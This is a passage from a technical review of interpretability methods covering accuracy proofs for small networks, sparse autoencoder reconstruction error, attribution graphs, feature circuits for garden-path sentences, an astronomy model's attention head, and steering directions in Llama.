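4. Count an input as proven if the margin is larger than this possible error.

If the right answer leads by 10 points and the error is at most 6, the real network must be right. If the error could be as large as 12, the method can't guarantee that the network is right, even if it is. Anything the explanation omits adds to the possible error and loosens the bound. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the calculation uses the real network's weights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that the method therefore assesses accuracy and simplicity together, which ablation scores do not.

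Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. Running every input gave an average accuracy of 100% and took 2.20 seconds per network. With the coset account, the proven lower bound on accuracy was 0% for every network. With the ρ-set account, it averaged 50.4%, and was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for the rest. This proof took 0.75 seconds, because the idealised network has the same margin on every input and needs only one run. The researchers could not get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

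Many of the failures were informative, because the researchers found that the weights of 45 networks departed from the ρ-set account, for example because *v* varied between neurons. The other 55 had an average bound of 91.7%. All 100 networks fitted both earlier papers' descriptions of individual neurons, so checking those descriptions would not have revealed that nearly half of the networks worked somewhat differently.

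A bound of 0% doesn't show that an explanation is false, because the bound also depends on how someone turns an informal account into a calculation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions about the coset account may have been too harsh. Noise can also lower the bound. Chughtai and colleagues could ablate the unexplained 12% of their neurons' variance without affecting the loss, but a proof has to allow for every small deviation pushing towards a wrong answer. Gross and colleagues, who worked with one-layer transformers that pick the largest of several numbers, call these "compounding structureless errors" and consider them a key obstacle. They are likely to be worse in larger networks, which have more components whose deviations can add up.

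### Whether a unique explanation exists

The accounts of S₅ turned out to be compatible, but different accounts of a network need not be. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions, which take true-or-false inputs and return true or false. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation and test each one against the field's criteria.

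Méloux and colleagues found that explanations were not unique in any of their experiments. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass a test of causal alignment, in which swapping internal values has to change the output as the algorithm predicts. The same algorithm could align with different parts of the network's activations. For example, "exactly one of A and B is true" is equivalent both to "A or B, but not both" and to "A without B, or B without A". These have different intermediate steps, but they can't be distinguished by their inputs and outputs. The experiments showed that looking inside the network doesn't always reveal which algorithm it uses either. Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation, and point to a framework that requires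 several complementary kinds of evidence.

Some of this variety may be superficial. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports experiments on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to predict the next token in repeated sequences such as "A B C D … A B C". The researchers divided tokens into four frequency bands, added a control group, and used an automated search to extract 75 circuits. The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were larger.

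But the differences had no reliable effect on what the circuits did. Connections that the search found for only one band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search within a band also produced different circuits, which suggests that the search picks one of many equivalent sets of connections. The same tests did detect separate mechanisms in small transformers that the researchers trained on a task with two different rules. Their main result does not rule out very small differences, or differences between token positions or between features inside a component.

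They saw this pattern only when they kept exactly the connections in each circuit. Keeping every outgoing connection of the circuit's components raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points and hid the differences. For the name-completion circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the test on individual connections gave the higher score, so neither test is always more lenient.

These results answer only part of the problem Méloux and colleagues raise. They show that different sets of connections can carry out the same computation, but not that a computation has only one correct interpretation, which was the issue in the S₅ dispute. Averaging over prompts can also lead to the opposite mistake, merging separate mechanisms into one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports one comparison in Llama-3.1-8B where the circuit for three-operand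 problems also handled two-operand problems, but the circuit for two-operand problems could not handle three operands.

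## Sparse features and attribution graphs: the part left in the error term

Individual neurons are usually poor units for explaining a language model, because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Since 2023, many researchers have instead used features, which are directions in activation space that a separate program learns and that often match a recognisable concept. A set of features almost never reproduces an activation exactly. The remainder is the error term, which can be a small share of the activation and still have a large effect on the output.

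### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector *x*, which typically has a few thousand entries, and assigns a strength *fᵢ* to each feature in its dictionary. Dictionaries range from thousands of features to tens of millions, but on any one token all except a few dozen or a few hundred have a strength of zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction *dᵢ* by its strength and adds up the results. With a constant vector *b* and an error *e*, the activation is:

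*x* = *b* + Σ *fᵢdᵢ* + *e*

Training reduces the squared length of the error but penalises using many features at once. Part of an activation can therefore stay in the error because describing it would take too many features.

A researcher can name a feature, for example "infectious mononucleosis", by reading the texts on which it is active, but the error has no such name. Adding the error to the reconstruction always gives the original activation, however poor the features are, because researchers compute the error by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation. They can therefore test the features only by using the reconstruction without the error.

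Some errors arise because the dictionary lacks a feature for something the model has learned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could list all the London boroughs, but a dictionary of 34 million features covered only about 60% of them.

### What the error costs

The simplest measure of the error is the fraction of variance unexplained. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic trained dictionaries of three sizes on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Each left at most 35% of the variance unexplained.

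A second measure is how much the loss rises when researchers replace the original activation with its reconstruction. They often convert this increase to a share of loss recovered, which can look excellent even when the model is clearly worse, as the opening section showed. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that scores based on zero ablation are not comparable with scores based on averages.

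The added loss can also be expressed as training compute, since models trained with more compute reach a lower loss. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues inserted the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features into GPT-4, and its loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute. This figure conveys the damage better than a recovered share close to 100%, though it doesn't mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its ability, because each further reduction in loss takes more compute than the last.

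An error that is small in terms of variance can still matter a lot. In the permutation networks, a component with little variance determined the answers. Conversely, Shi and colleagues describe a case from work by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the highest variance had no function after the first token. An ordinary dictionary used 593 features to represent that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two.

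An error's effect on the loss depends on its direction as well as its size. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reviews experiments on this. Gurnee found that autoencoder errors raise the loss more than random changes of the same length do, and called the errors "pathological". Later experiments replaced the random changes with steps in the direction from one real activation to another, and the difference disappeared. The errors therefore seem to do more damage than random noise because they lie in directions the model uses.

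### What the error contains

Researchers call the missing part of the activation "dark matter". Engels and colleagues studied it in published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. For a given dictionary, the activation completely determines the error, so they asked how simple the relationship is. They fitted a linear map from the activation to the error and tested it on held-out activations.

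The map explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the dictionary. A linear function of the activation also explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. One possible reason the map can predict the error is that reconstructions tend to be too short, by about 10% in these dictionaries. But if the map were only correcting for this, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1, and the measured similarity was about 0.5.

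Features missing from the dictionary would produce this kind of linear error. If the model represents a London borough along some direction and the dictionary has no feature for it, that part of the activation stays in the error. A linear map can recover that part, but doing so doesn't identify the feature. Shi and colleagues point out that Engels and colleagues averaged their scores over the coordinates of the error vector, so 72% is not necessarily the share of the total error that is predictable.

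Engels and colleagues then measured what remained after they added the linear prediction *Bx* to the reconstruction *x̂*:

Nonlinear share = 1 − R²(*x*, *x̂* + *Bx*)

In the middle layers, the nonlinear error's share of the total variance stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, provided the number of active features stayed the same. Suppose a small dictionary misses 30% of the variance and a linear map can predict half of that, leaving a nonlinear share of 15%. A larger dictionary might miss only 20%, and a linear map might predict a quarter of that, again leaving 15%. The larger dictionary has reduced only the linear part of the error. In other layers, the nonlinear share fell somewhat with larger dictionaries.

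For one layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, Engels and colleagues fitted the total error to a curve, which Shi and colleagues give as:

Fraction of variance unexplained = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^−0.317

According to this curve, expanding the dictionary from 16,384 features to about a million reduces the unexplained variance from 31% to 22%, and no dictionary, however large, would reduce it below 18.6%. This limit is higher than the constant nonlinear share, so some linear error would remain as well. But the limit is extrapolated beyond existing dictionaries, and it applies to dictionaries with about 60 active features per token. Allowing more active features would reduce the error but make the descriptions longer.

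Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues had also needed a constant to fit their results, and suggested that activations might contain a component without sparse structure, similar to random noise. In their experiments, doubling a dictionary's size cut the reducible part of the error by about a sixth on GPT-2 small's activations, but by only about 3% on random data.

Engels and colleagues ran several tests of whether the two parts of the error differ. New autoencoders left 59% of the variance unexplained when trained on the nonlinear part and 54% when trained on the linear part. Features from the nonlinear part were also slightly harder to interpret. These differences are modest, so the nonlinear part may contain some ordinary features. Both parts matter to the model's performance, since adding either one back to the reconstruction reduced the loss roughly in proportion to that part's size.

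Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and replaced the encoder with a search for better feature strengths on each activation. This reduced the total error by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear share. The outputs of autoencoders on earlier components predicted some of the nonlinear error, amounting to at most about 10% of the total error. Larger dictionaries made their largest errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones. This evidence suggests that enlarging the dictionary will not by itself eliminate the error, but it doesn't show whether the nonlinear part comes from the model's own representations or from the autoencoder.

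O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries only on medical questions and answers. These explained about 15 to 20% more of the variance than the general-purpose dictionaries for the same Gemma 2 models, and left less linear error. This supports the view that much of the linear error consists of features that a general dictionary has no room for. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that a dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature a domain requires, but this is hard to establish while some error remains.

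### Replacing a model's layers with features

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation at one point in a model. To explain an output, researchers also need to know how features at one layer produce features at the next. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed a method for this. They replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts each MLP's output using sparse features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

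Ameisen et al. (2025) trained transcoders on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features and an average error of about 21.7%. They then replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model with its transcoder and called the result the replacement model. They tested it only on prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence. The two models had the same most likely next token on 50% of these prompts. Reconstruction errors that average 11.5% can therefore compound across layers and change the most likely token in half of these cases.

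To study one prompt, the researchers made two changes that bring the output back into exact agreement with the original:

1. At each layer and token position, they add the reconstruction error back as a fixed number.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the residual stream, at their values in the original run.

The result is a local replacement model. It gives the right output by construction, so the agreement is no evidence that the features are correct. With attention frozen, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution from node *s* to node *t* is:

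*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*(*s*) × *w*(*s* → *t*)

Here *a* is the strength of the earlier feature and *w* is the weight of the connection on this prompt. If a feature's total input is 10, for instance, 7 might come from earlier features and 3 from errors.

An attribution graph shows these contributions. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. An error node contributes to later nodes but has no inputs, so a researcher cannot trace a cause back past it.

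The 18-layer model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the attribution graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate features that promote words with "D", "A" and "G" in the right places, and these promote "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym that already has an "N". The word "National" contributes very little. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method holds fixed.

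### How much of a graph passes through error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on errors. They first replace every contribution with its absolute value and scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to 1. If *A* is now the matrix of these scaled contributions, the influence of one node on another through all possible routes is:

*B* = *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + … = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹ − *I*

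The first term counts direct connections, the second counts routes of two steps, and so on (*I* is the identity matrix). The scores are then:

- Replacement score = *T* / (*T* + *E*), where *T* is the total influence of the prompt's tokens on the output and *E* is that of the error nodes.
- Completeness score = Σ *r*(*n*)(1 − *ε*(*n*)) / Σ *r*(*n*), where *r*(*n*) is the influence of node *n* on the output and *ε*(*n*) is the share of its input that comes from error nodes.

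The replacement score is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output reaches one of the prompt's tokens without first landing on an error node. At each step, the walk chooses an input with probability equal to its share of the current node's input. Completeness gives each node partial credit for the share of its inputs that the features explain.

The table compares the 18-layer model's cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, that have the same total number of features.

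| | Cross-layer | One per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement score | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| Completeness score | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Average path length | 2.3 steps | 3.7 steps |

The cross-layer version has a much better replacement score, even though the two versions are almost equal on completeness. Shi and colleagues suggest that shorter paths have fewer chances to pass through an error node, and a rough calculation supports this. If each step avoids an error node with a probability of 0.80, a path of 2.3 steps avoids them about 60% of the time. With a probability of 0.78 and 3.7 steps, the figure is about 40%. Both figures are close to the reported scores.

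But a shorter path isn't always more accurate. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the version with one transcoder per layer shows features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing one another across several layers. The cross-layer version collapses such chains into a few early features. If the original model also uses such a chain, the simpler graph describes a different mechanism from the model's.

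A replacement score of 0.61 means that 39% of the weighted influence starts at error nodes, not that features account for 61% of the output's logit. The calculation uses absolute values, so an error that lowers the logit counts the same as one that raises it.

The scores also do not penalise a graph for leaving frozen attention patterns unexplained. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph links the first "Sally" directly to the output but does not show why the model attended to it. An induction head would find it by matching the word "Aunt", and this step is the most interesting part of the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues admit that in many cases this limitation makes the graphs "essentially useless". A graph could therefore have no error nodes and still omit the main step.

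### Publishing a graph that is incomplete

The full graph for a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers remove the less influential ones. For another acronym, their default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.70. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.58 with 27. They then group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram. They choose not to measure how much of the behaviour the diagram covers, because it omits necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate a maths problem.

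The published mechanism for a prompt is therefore a claim that certain features affect the output by a certain route. The researchers test this claim by changing those features in the original model. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph shows one route that estimates the size of the answer and another that computes its last digit. When the researchers reversed the strength of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as it should if the routes are separate. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which has no such clear interpretation.

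An experiment like this can confirm a route regardless of what passes through the error nodes. If the features for "Digital" help to produce the "D" in "DAG", reversing them should weaken the "D", even if an error node also carries information about "Digital". But the experiment can't show that the route is the only one or the largest. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this, calling their circuits "only a partial description of the model's computation".

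Their tests are also lenient in some ways. Setting features to zero often did not change the output meaningfully, so they set them to negative values instead. They suspect this was necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. They also tested different ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. With attention frozen, the first link in a chain is almost certain to pass the test, so the informative results are those for later links.

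Across 20 prompts, the graphs' predictions of one feature's influence on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects of ablating the first. Making the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model produced similar effects one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The agreement became much worse over further layers, so short chains in a graph are more reliable than long ones.

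On some prompts, the error nodes hide the mechanism completely. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused one prompt that used scrambled spelling and capitals to request malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers could not trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had probably seen little such text in training. This seriously limits the method's use in safety work, where unusual prompts are often the ones that matter.

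In a companion paper, the Anthropic team applied the method to nine kinds of behaviour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including planning and refusals. They said their graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples were successes. The figure is their own judgement, which they note is hard to quantify precisely. Even for the successful prompts, they say the graphs cover only a fraction of the model's mechanisms.

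### Why the published leftovers can't be ranked

Shi and colleagues collected figures like these in a table of published dark matter. The version below restates each as the part left over.

| Source | What it counts | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Variance of activations in Claude 3 Sonnet | At most 35% |
| Engels and colleagues | Variance of activations in Gemma 2 9B, extrapolated to an unlimited dictionary | 18.6% |
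| Ameisen and colleagues | Weighted influence in graphs of an 18-layer model | 39% |
| Anthropic's companion paper | Prompts without a satisfying explanation | About 75% |

The first two figures describe activations, the third describes influence inside a replacement model, and the fourth counts prompts. No formula converts one into another, so they don't show that the Gemma dictionaries explain twice as much as the graphs.

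The first two are not directly comparable either, although both measure variance, because one is a bound for existing dictionaries, the other is a limit that nobody has reached, and they come from different models. Independent researchers can check the Gemma result, but the other three depend on models that Anthropic has not released.

Keeping the error nodes in a graph at least shows where the explanation stops. Shi and colleagues cite work on feature circuits in which Marks and colleagues removed these nodes. Removing those in the residual stream severely damaged the circuit's performance, while removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less damage. If a circuit matches the model only with its error nodes in place, part of its score comes from computation that nobody has explained.

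### Avoiding the reconstruction

Since the error comes from replacing a model's own units with learned features, some researchers have tried to avoid this replacement. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. For simple tasks such as closing a quotation in Python code, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the task loss below a set level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

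These circuits consist of the model's own neurons and connections, so they have no reconstruction error. They still leave some of the model's behaviour unexplained, because the researchers accept a circuit once it performs well enough. The method also works mainly on models built for it. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues report that sparser weights make a model less capable, and that scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable remains difficult. Their results on explaining existing models are preliminary.

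Arora and colleagues, who supplied the formula for the recovered share, found that circuits made of MLP neurons in ordinary models can be about as small as circuits made of autoencoder features. Roughly 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did substantially better than neurons on all their measures. This result seems to contradict theirs, but the two teams tested different things. Ameisen and colleagues set weakly active neurons to zero and measured how easy the remaining neurons were to interpret and how well they reproduced the model. Arora and colleagues asked how few neurons a circuit needs. A circuit of neurons has no error nodes for the MLPs, but a neuron that responds to several unrelated things can be just as hard to interpret as an error node.

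Parameter decomposition splits a model's weights, rather than its activations, into simple components. The components should add up to the original weights, and the model should need only a few of them on any given input. If they add up exactly, no part of the weights is left out. Researchers still have to decide which components matter for a prompt and work out what each one does, so the unexplained part consists of the components they switch off or can't interpret. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues listed this approach among those that had shown initial success in small-scale settings.

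## Two small shares reported differently: garden-path sentences and an astronomy model

Researchers who build circuits out of features usually label each feature by hand, so they may stop long before a circuit accounts for the whole behaviour. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) stopped at recovered shares as low as 7% and kept their circuits as a partial account. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) measured a share of 3% and concluded that the effect they were tracing does not run mainly through the components they tested. Both conclusions are reasonable because the two teams asked different questions.

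### Two kinds of misleading sentence

A garden-path sentence at first suggests one structure but turns out to have another. Hanna and Mueller used fragments that end while both structures are still possible. For example, "After the politician signed the bill" can continue with a comma if "the bill" is the object of "signed", or with "was" if "the bill" begins the main clause. Linguists call this type NP/Z because the verb has either a noun phrase as its object or no object ("zero"). In an NP/S fragment such as "The guitarist knew the song", "the song" can be the object, followed by a full stop, or it can begin an embedded sentence, as in "knew the song was too long".

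For 24 fragments of each type, they compared the model's preference for the punctuation mark, which fits the misleading reading, with its preference for "was". Pythia-70m, a very small language model, favoured the comma on NP/Z fragments and "was" on NP/S fragments. This agrees with studies of human readers, who have less trouble with "was" after NP/S fragments than after NP/Z fragments. The model also responded correctly when the verb allowed only one reading, as with "rejected" (which needs an object) or "arrived" (which can't have one). These results show that the model has the behaviour, but not which parts produce it.

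### Building a sparse feature circuit

To find those parts, Hanna and Mueller followed a method from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. It has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to split the activations of every layer into features and an error. Each feature or error at each token position becomes a possible node of the circuit.
2. Estimate how much the behaviour metric would change if each node's activation were replaced. The estimate multiplies the size of the replacement by the gradient, which is the rate at which the metric responds to that activation. Averaging the gradient over ten points between the old and new activations makes the estimate more accurate in early layers.
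3. Average the estimates over the dataset and keep the nodes whose effects, positive or negative, exceed a threshold.
4. Estimate the effects of the connections between nodes in a similar way, and apply a threshold to those too.

The threshold determines the size of the circuit. Marks and colleagues tested the method on subject-verb agreement in sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees has". They chose thresholds that would leave few enough nodes to label by hand, which gave 86 nodes in Pythia-70M and 223 in the larger Gemma 2 2B. Both circuits had a recovered share of 0.21. On average across four sentence structures, circuits of about 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma recovered more than half of the behaviour. Ablating only a few of a circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, so these nodes matter more than one might infer from a share of 0.21.

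A circuit can also be useful whatever share of the behaviour it accounts for. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier based on Pythia to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. They found a circuit of 67 features and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. Ablating those 55 raised the classifier's accuracy on a balanced set of biographies from 61.9% to 88.5%, while ablating random features made almost no difference.

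### Recovered shares from 0.07 to 3.48

Hanna and Mueller labelled every feature in their Pythia and Gemma circuits. The circuits had these recovered shares:

| Model | Sentence type | Features | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | NP/S | 155 | 0.20 |
| Pythia-70m | NP/Z | 65 | 3.48 |
| Gemma 2 2B | NP/S | 179 | 0.07 |
| Gemma 2 2B | NP/Z | 182 | 0.23 |

The shares also include the contribution of some features outside the circuits. Marks and colleagues had ignored the first third of each circuit when scoring it, because early features often detect particular words and their test sentences contained different words from the sentences used to find the circuit. Hanna and Mueller used the same sentences for both purposes, but many word detectors still fell below the threshold because their words occurred in only one sentence. They therefore left all features intact in the embeddings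 and layer 0 of Pythia, and in layers 0 to 2 of Gemma. The circuit's share of 0.20 was therefore measured with information about the words in the sentence already available to the model.

A share above 1 is possible because features push the output in both directions. Suppose the fully ablated model favours the comma by 5 points and the intact model favours it by 4, so the model's features together move the margin 1 point towards "was". A circuit that keeps the features for "was" but omits many of those for the comma might reduce the margin to 1.52. That is a move of 3.48 points instead of 1, so its recovered share would be 3.48. Hanna and Mueller give this kind of explanation, saying they have probably missed many features that promote the misleading reading. The explanation requires the ablated model to favour the comma more than the intact one does, which is plausible because commas are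 common, but they do not report the ablated model's margin.

Hanna and Mueller's averaging method may also have contributed. They calculated a ratio for each of only 24 sentences and then averaged the ratios, so a few extreme ones, like those in the name-completion task, could dominate the result.

Hanna and Mueller take the 0.07 to mean that the circuit needs many more features to capture the full mechanism, which they find unsurprising in a larger model. As they lowered the threshold, the shares moved slowly and unevenly towards 1. Getting close to 1 took many hundreds of features in Pythia and more than a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand. Automated labelling didn't solve the problem because it tended to miss grammatical patterns.

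The two Pythia scores are in the main text, next to a statement that the authors "cannot claim to have annotated the full mechanism". The two Gemma scores are in an appendix, along with most of the other Gemma results and the scoring details.

### Evidence from changing the features

The paper's main conclusions rest on other experiments. Some late features in the circuits were active on subjects, others on objects, and others at the ends of clauses. If the model uses these features as labelled, changing them should change which reading its predictions favour.

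Hanna and Mueller switched the subject features on and the object features off at the final noun of NP/Z fragments. They also moved the end-of-clause signal from the noun back to the verb. Pythia then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. The opposite kind of change made the full stop the more likely continuation on NP/S fragments. Changing the same number of random features had no effect. They repeated the test on a benchmark with nearly 8,000 sentences of each type, and the ranking of the continuations reversed again.

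The result for Gemma on NP/S fragments was less convincing. The intervention raised the probability of the full stop from 0.000005 to 0.004 and reduced that of "was" to almost zero. The full stop was now more likely than "was", but some other continuation was probably more likely than either.

Hanna and Mueller also found that features for both readings were active on the same fragment, which suggests that the model represents both possibilities at once. To check this, they trained small classifiers to predict grammatical relations from Pythia's activations. The classifiers gave both readings a moderate probability. Between 35 and 45% of the circuit's features in layers 3 and 4 were among those that most influenced the classifiers, while almost none would be expected to be by chance.

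### One attention head and four candidate relays

Zhang and colleagues studied AION-1, a transformer trained on more than 200 million astronomical observations. They used it to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, which indicates how far away the galaxy is. Predictions from brightness measurements alone had an R² of 0.869. Adding images raised this to 0.931, and the researchers wanted to know which parts of the model produce the improvement.

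Most of the improvement from images depends on one attention head, Head 3 in the first of the model's 12 blocks. Setting this head's output to zero lowered R² by 0.052, while zeroing any other head in the block lowered it by no more than 0.003. When the researchers kept Head 3 and replaced the outputs of the block's other 11 heads with their averages, the model retained 96% of the improvement. Zeroing Head 3 had the largest effect on the dustiest fifth of galaxies, where it lowered R² by 0.108.

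Head 3 is clearly important under either ablation, but the size of its share depends on which one is used. The loss of 0.052 is about 85% of the total improvement of about 0.061. Replacing the head's output with its average lowered R² by 0.099, or about 160% of the improvement. This share exceeds 100% because the ablated model did worse than one given no images.

The researchers then tested whether later heads relay its effect to the output. They estimated the importance of all 144 heads and ablated the five outside the first block that looked most important for dusty galaxies. The four that passed their threshold became the candidate mediators. Each had a small effect when ablated, but such a head can still relay much of another head's effect.

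Path patching gave the first evidence against this. Removing Head 3's output from what a single later head received reproduced at most 7% of Head 3's effect on the predictions, compared with at most 0.2% for control heads. The later heads' outputs changed a great deal, so these heads do respond to Head 3, but their response has little influence on the predicted redshift.

Testing one connection at a time can miss heads that work together, as the backup heads in GPT-2 showed. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested all four candidates jointly:

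1. Run the model normally and save the outputs of the four heads.
2. Set Head 3's output to zero, let the rest of the model respond, and measure the fall in R².
3. Set Head 3's output to zero again, but freeze the four heads at their saved outputs so that the damage cannot spread through them. Measure the fall in R² again.

The mediated fraction is:

*M* = 1 − (effect with the mediators frozen) / (effect without freezing)

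*M* is the fraction of the damage that freezing the four heads prevents. It would be 1 if Head 3's whole effect ran through those heads, and normally 0 if none of it did. For the dustiest fifth of galaxies, *M* was 0.030 (95% interval −0.006 to 0.064), so a fall of 0.108 in R² would still be about 0.105 with the four heads frozen.

Freezing heads can also disturb the model in ways unrelated to mediation, so the researchers repeated the test with four control heads from the same blocks. For these, *M* was −0.041, so freezing them made the damage slightly worse. The candidates' figure is positive and about 7 percentage points higher. Zhang and colleagues overlook this difference in sign when they describe the two results as similar in magnitude. If the controls show how much freezing distorts the measurement, the four candidate heads may carry about 7% of the effect instead of 3%, which would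 still leave most of it unexplained.

The researchers say Head 3's effect could still pass through the MLPs, through many heads that each contribute a little, or directly through the residual stream to the small network that predicts the redshift. They also could not determine what Head 3 computes. They tested several operations that astronomers would expect, such as correcting for dust in the Milky Way, and none matched its behaviour.

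### Why one share counted as a partial account

The figures 0.20 and 0.030 measure different things. Hanna and Mueller kept the circuit and the early layers intact and disabled the rest of the model, so their figure is the share of the behaviour that the circuit can produce without the rest. Zhang and colleagues damaged one head and protected four others, so their figure is the share of the damage that passes through those four. A component can score high on one test and low on the other.

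Hanna and Mueller wanted to know whether the model uses grammatical features. A small set of features can show that it does if changing them has the predicted effect and changing random features does not. The set could only be as large as two people could label, so the low shares mostly indicate how much labelling remains. The researchers made a comparison with random features for the interventions but not for the shares, so it is hard to tell whether 0.07 is more than 179 random features would recover.

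Zhang and colleagues asked how much of a known effect passes through four particular heads, so a low share answers their question. They had chosen the heads before the joint test, measured the total effect, and included controls. Their path-patching result of 7% was well above the controls' 0.2%, which would also have supported a claim that some of these heads relay a small part of the effect. But they were looking for a dominant relay, and reported finding none among the heads tested.

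Negative conclusions need better coverage than positive ones, which is a problem for one of Hanna and Mueller's findings. They tested whether a model reuses its grammatical features when it answers a question about a garden-path sentence, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled." Only Gemma could answer such questions reliably. Its circuits for the questions shared 0% of their features with the NP/S circuit and 0.2% with the NP/Z circuit, and changing the grammatical features barely affected its answers. Hanna and Mueller concluded that Gemma does not repair its earlier reading of the sentence. But those two circuits recovered only 7% and 23% of the original behaviour, so the model could be reusing features that neither circuit includes. The main text reports the comparison, but the two shares appear only in the appendix.

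## Single directions that carry part of a behaviour, or more than all of it

The smallest mechanism that researchers propose is a single direction in activation space. A direction *v* is a vector of length 1, and the component of an activation *h* along it is the number *h* · *v*. Researchers who say that the direction carries a behaviour are claiming that this number largely determines whether the behaviour occurs, whatever the other dimensions of the activation contain.

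Researchers usually test such a claim in two ways:

- Adding the direction, *h* + *αv*, tests whether it is sufficient to produce the behaviour. The number *α* sets the strength of the push.
- Removing it, *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*, tests whether the behaviour needs it, because later layers can then read nothing along *v*.

Like either of the redundant heads in the opening section, a direction can pass the first test and fail the second.

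### Clarifying questions in Llama

In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) applied both tests to Llama 3.3 70B. The prompts conflicted mildly with values that developers commonly train into models, for instance by asking for a message with an unkind premise. On 42 of 100 prompts, Llama asked a clarifying question instead of answering, a behaviour Jalal-Kamali calls a derail. A panel of language models labelled the responses.

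To find a direction, Jalal-Kamali took Llama's activations at the end of each prompt, in layer 40 of 80, and subtracted the average for the other prompts from the average for the derailed ones. Half of the prompts supplied the direction and the other half tested it. Adding it at different strengths changed the derail rate steadily:

| Strength *α* | −12 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
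| Derailed answers | 0% | 4% | 16% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 86% |

The abstract reports that the direction drives the behaviour "from 0% to 86%", but the 0% comes from pushing strongly against the direction. Llama's normal rate is 40%, so the increase from normal behaviour is from 40% to 86%. A push of 12 is also about as long as a typical activation in that layer, so it may have effects that the direction never has in normal use.

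For the second test, Jalal-Kamali removed the direction at all 80 layers, because later layers could otherwise add it back. Jalal-Kamali then did a second run with the roles of the two halves of the prompts swapped. The table gives the number of derailed answers out of 50.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 21 | 23 |
| Fitted direction removed | 9 | 5 |
| Random direction removed | 19 | 23 |

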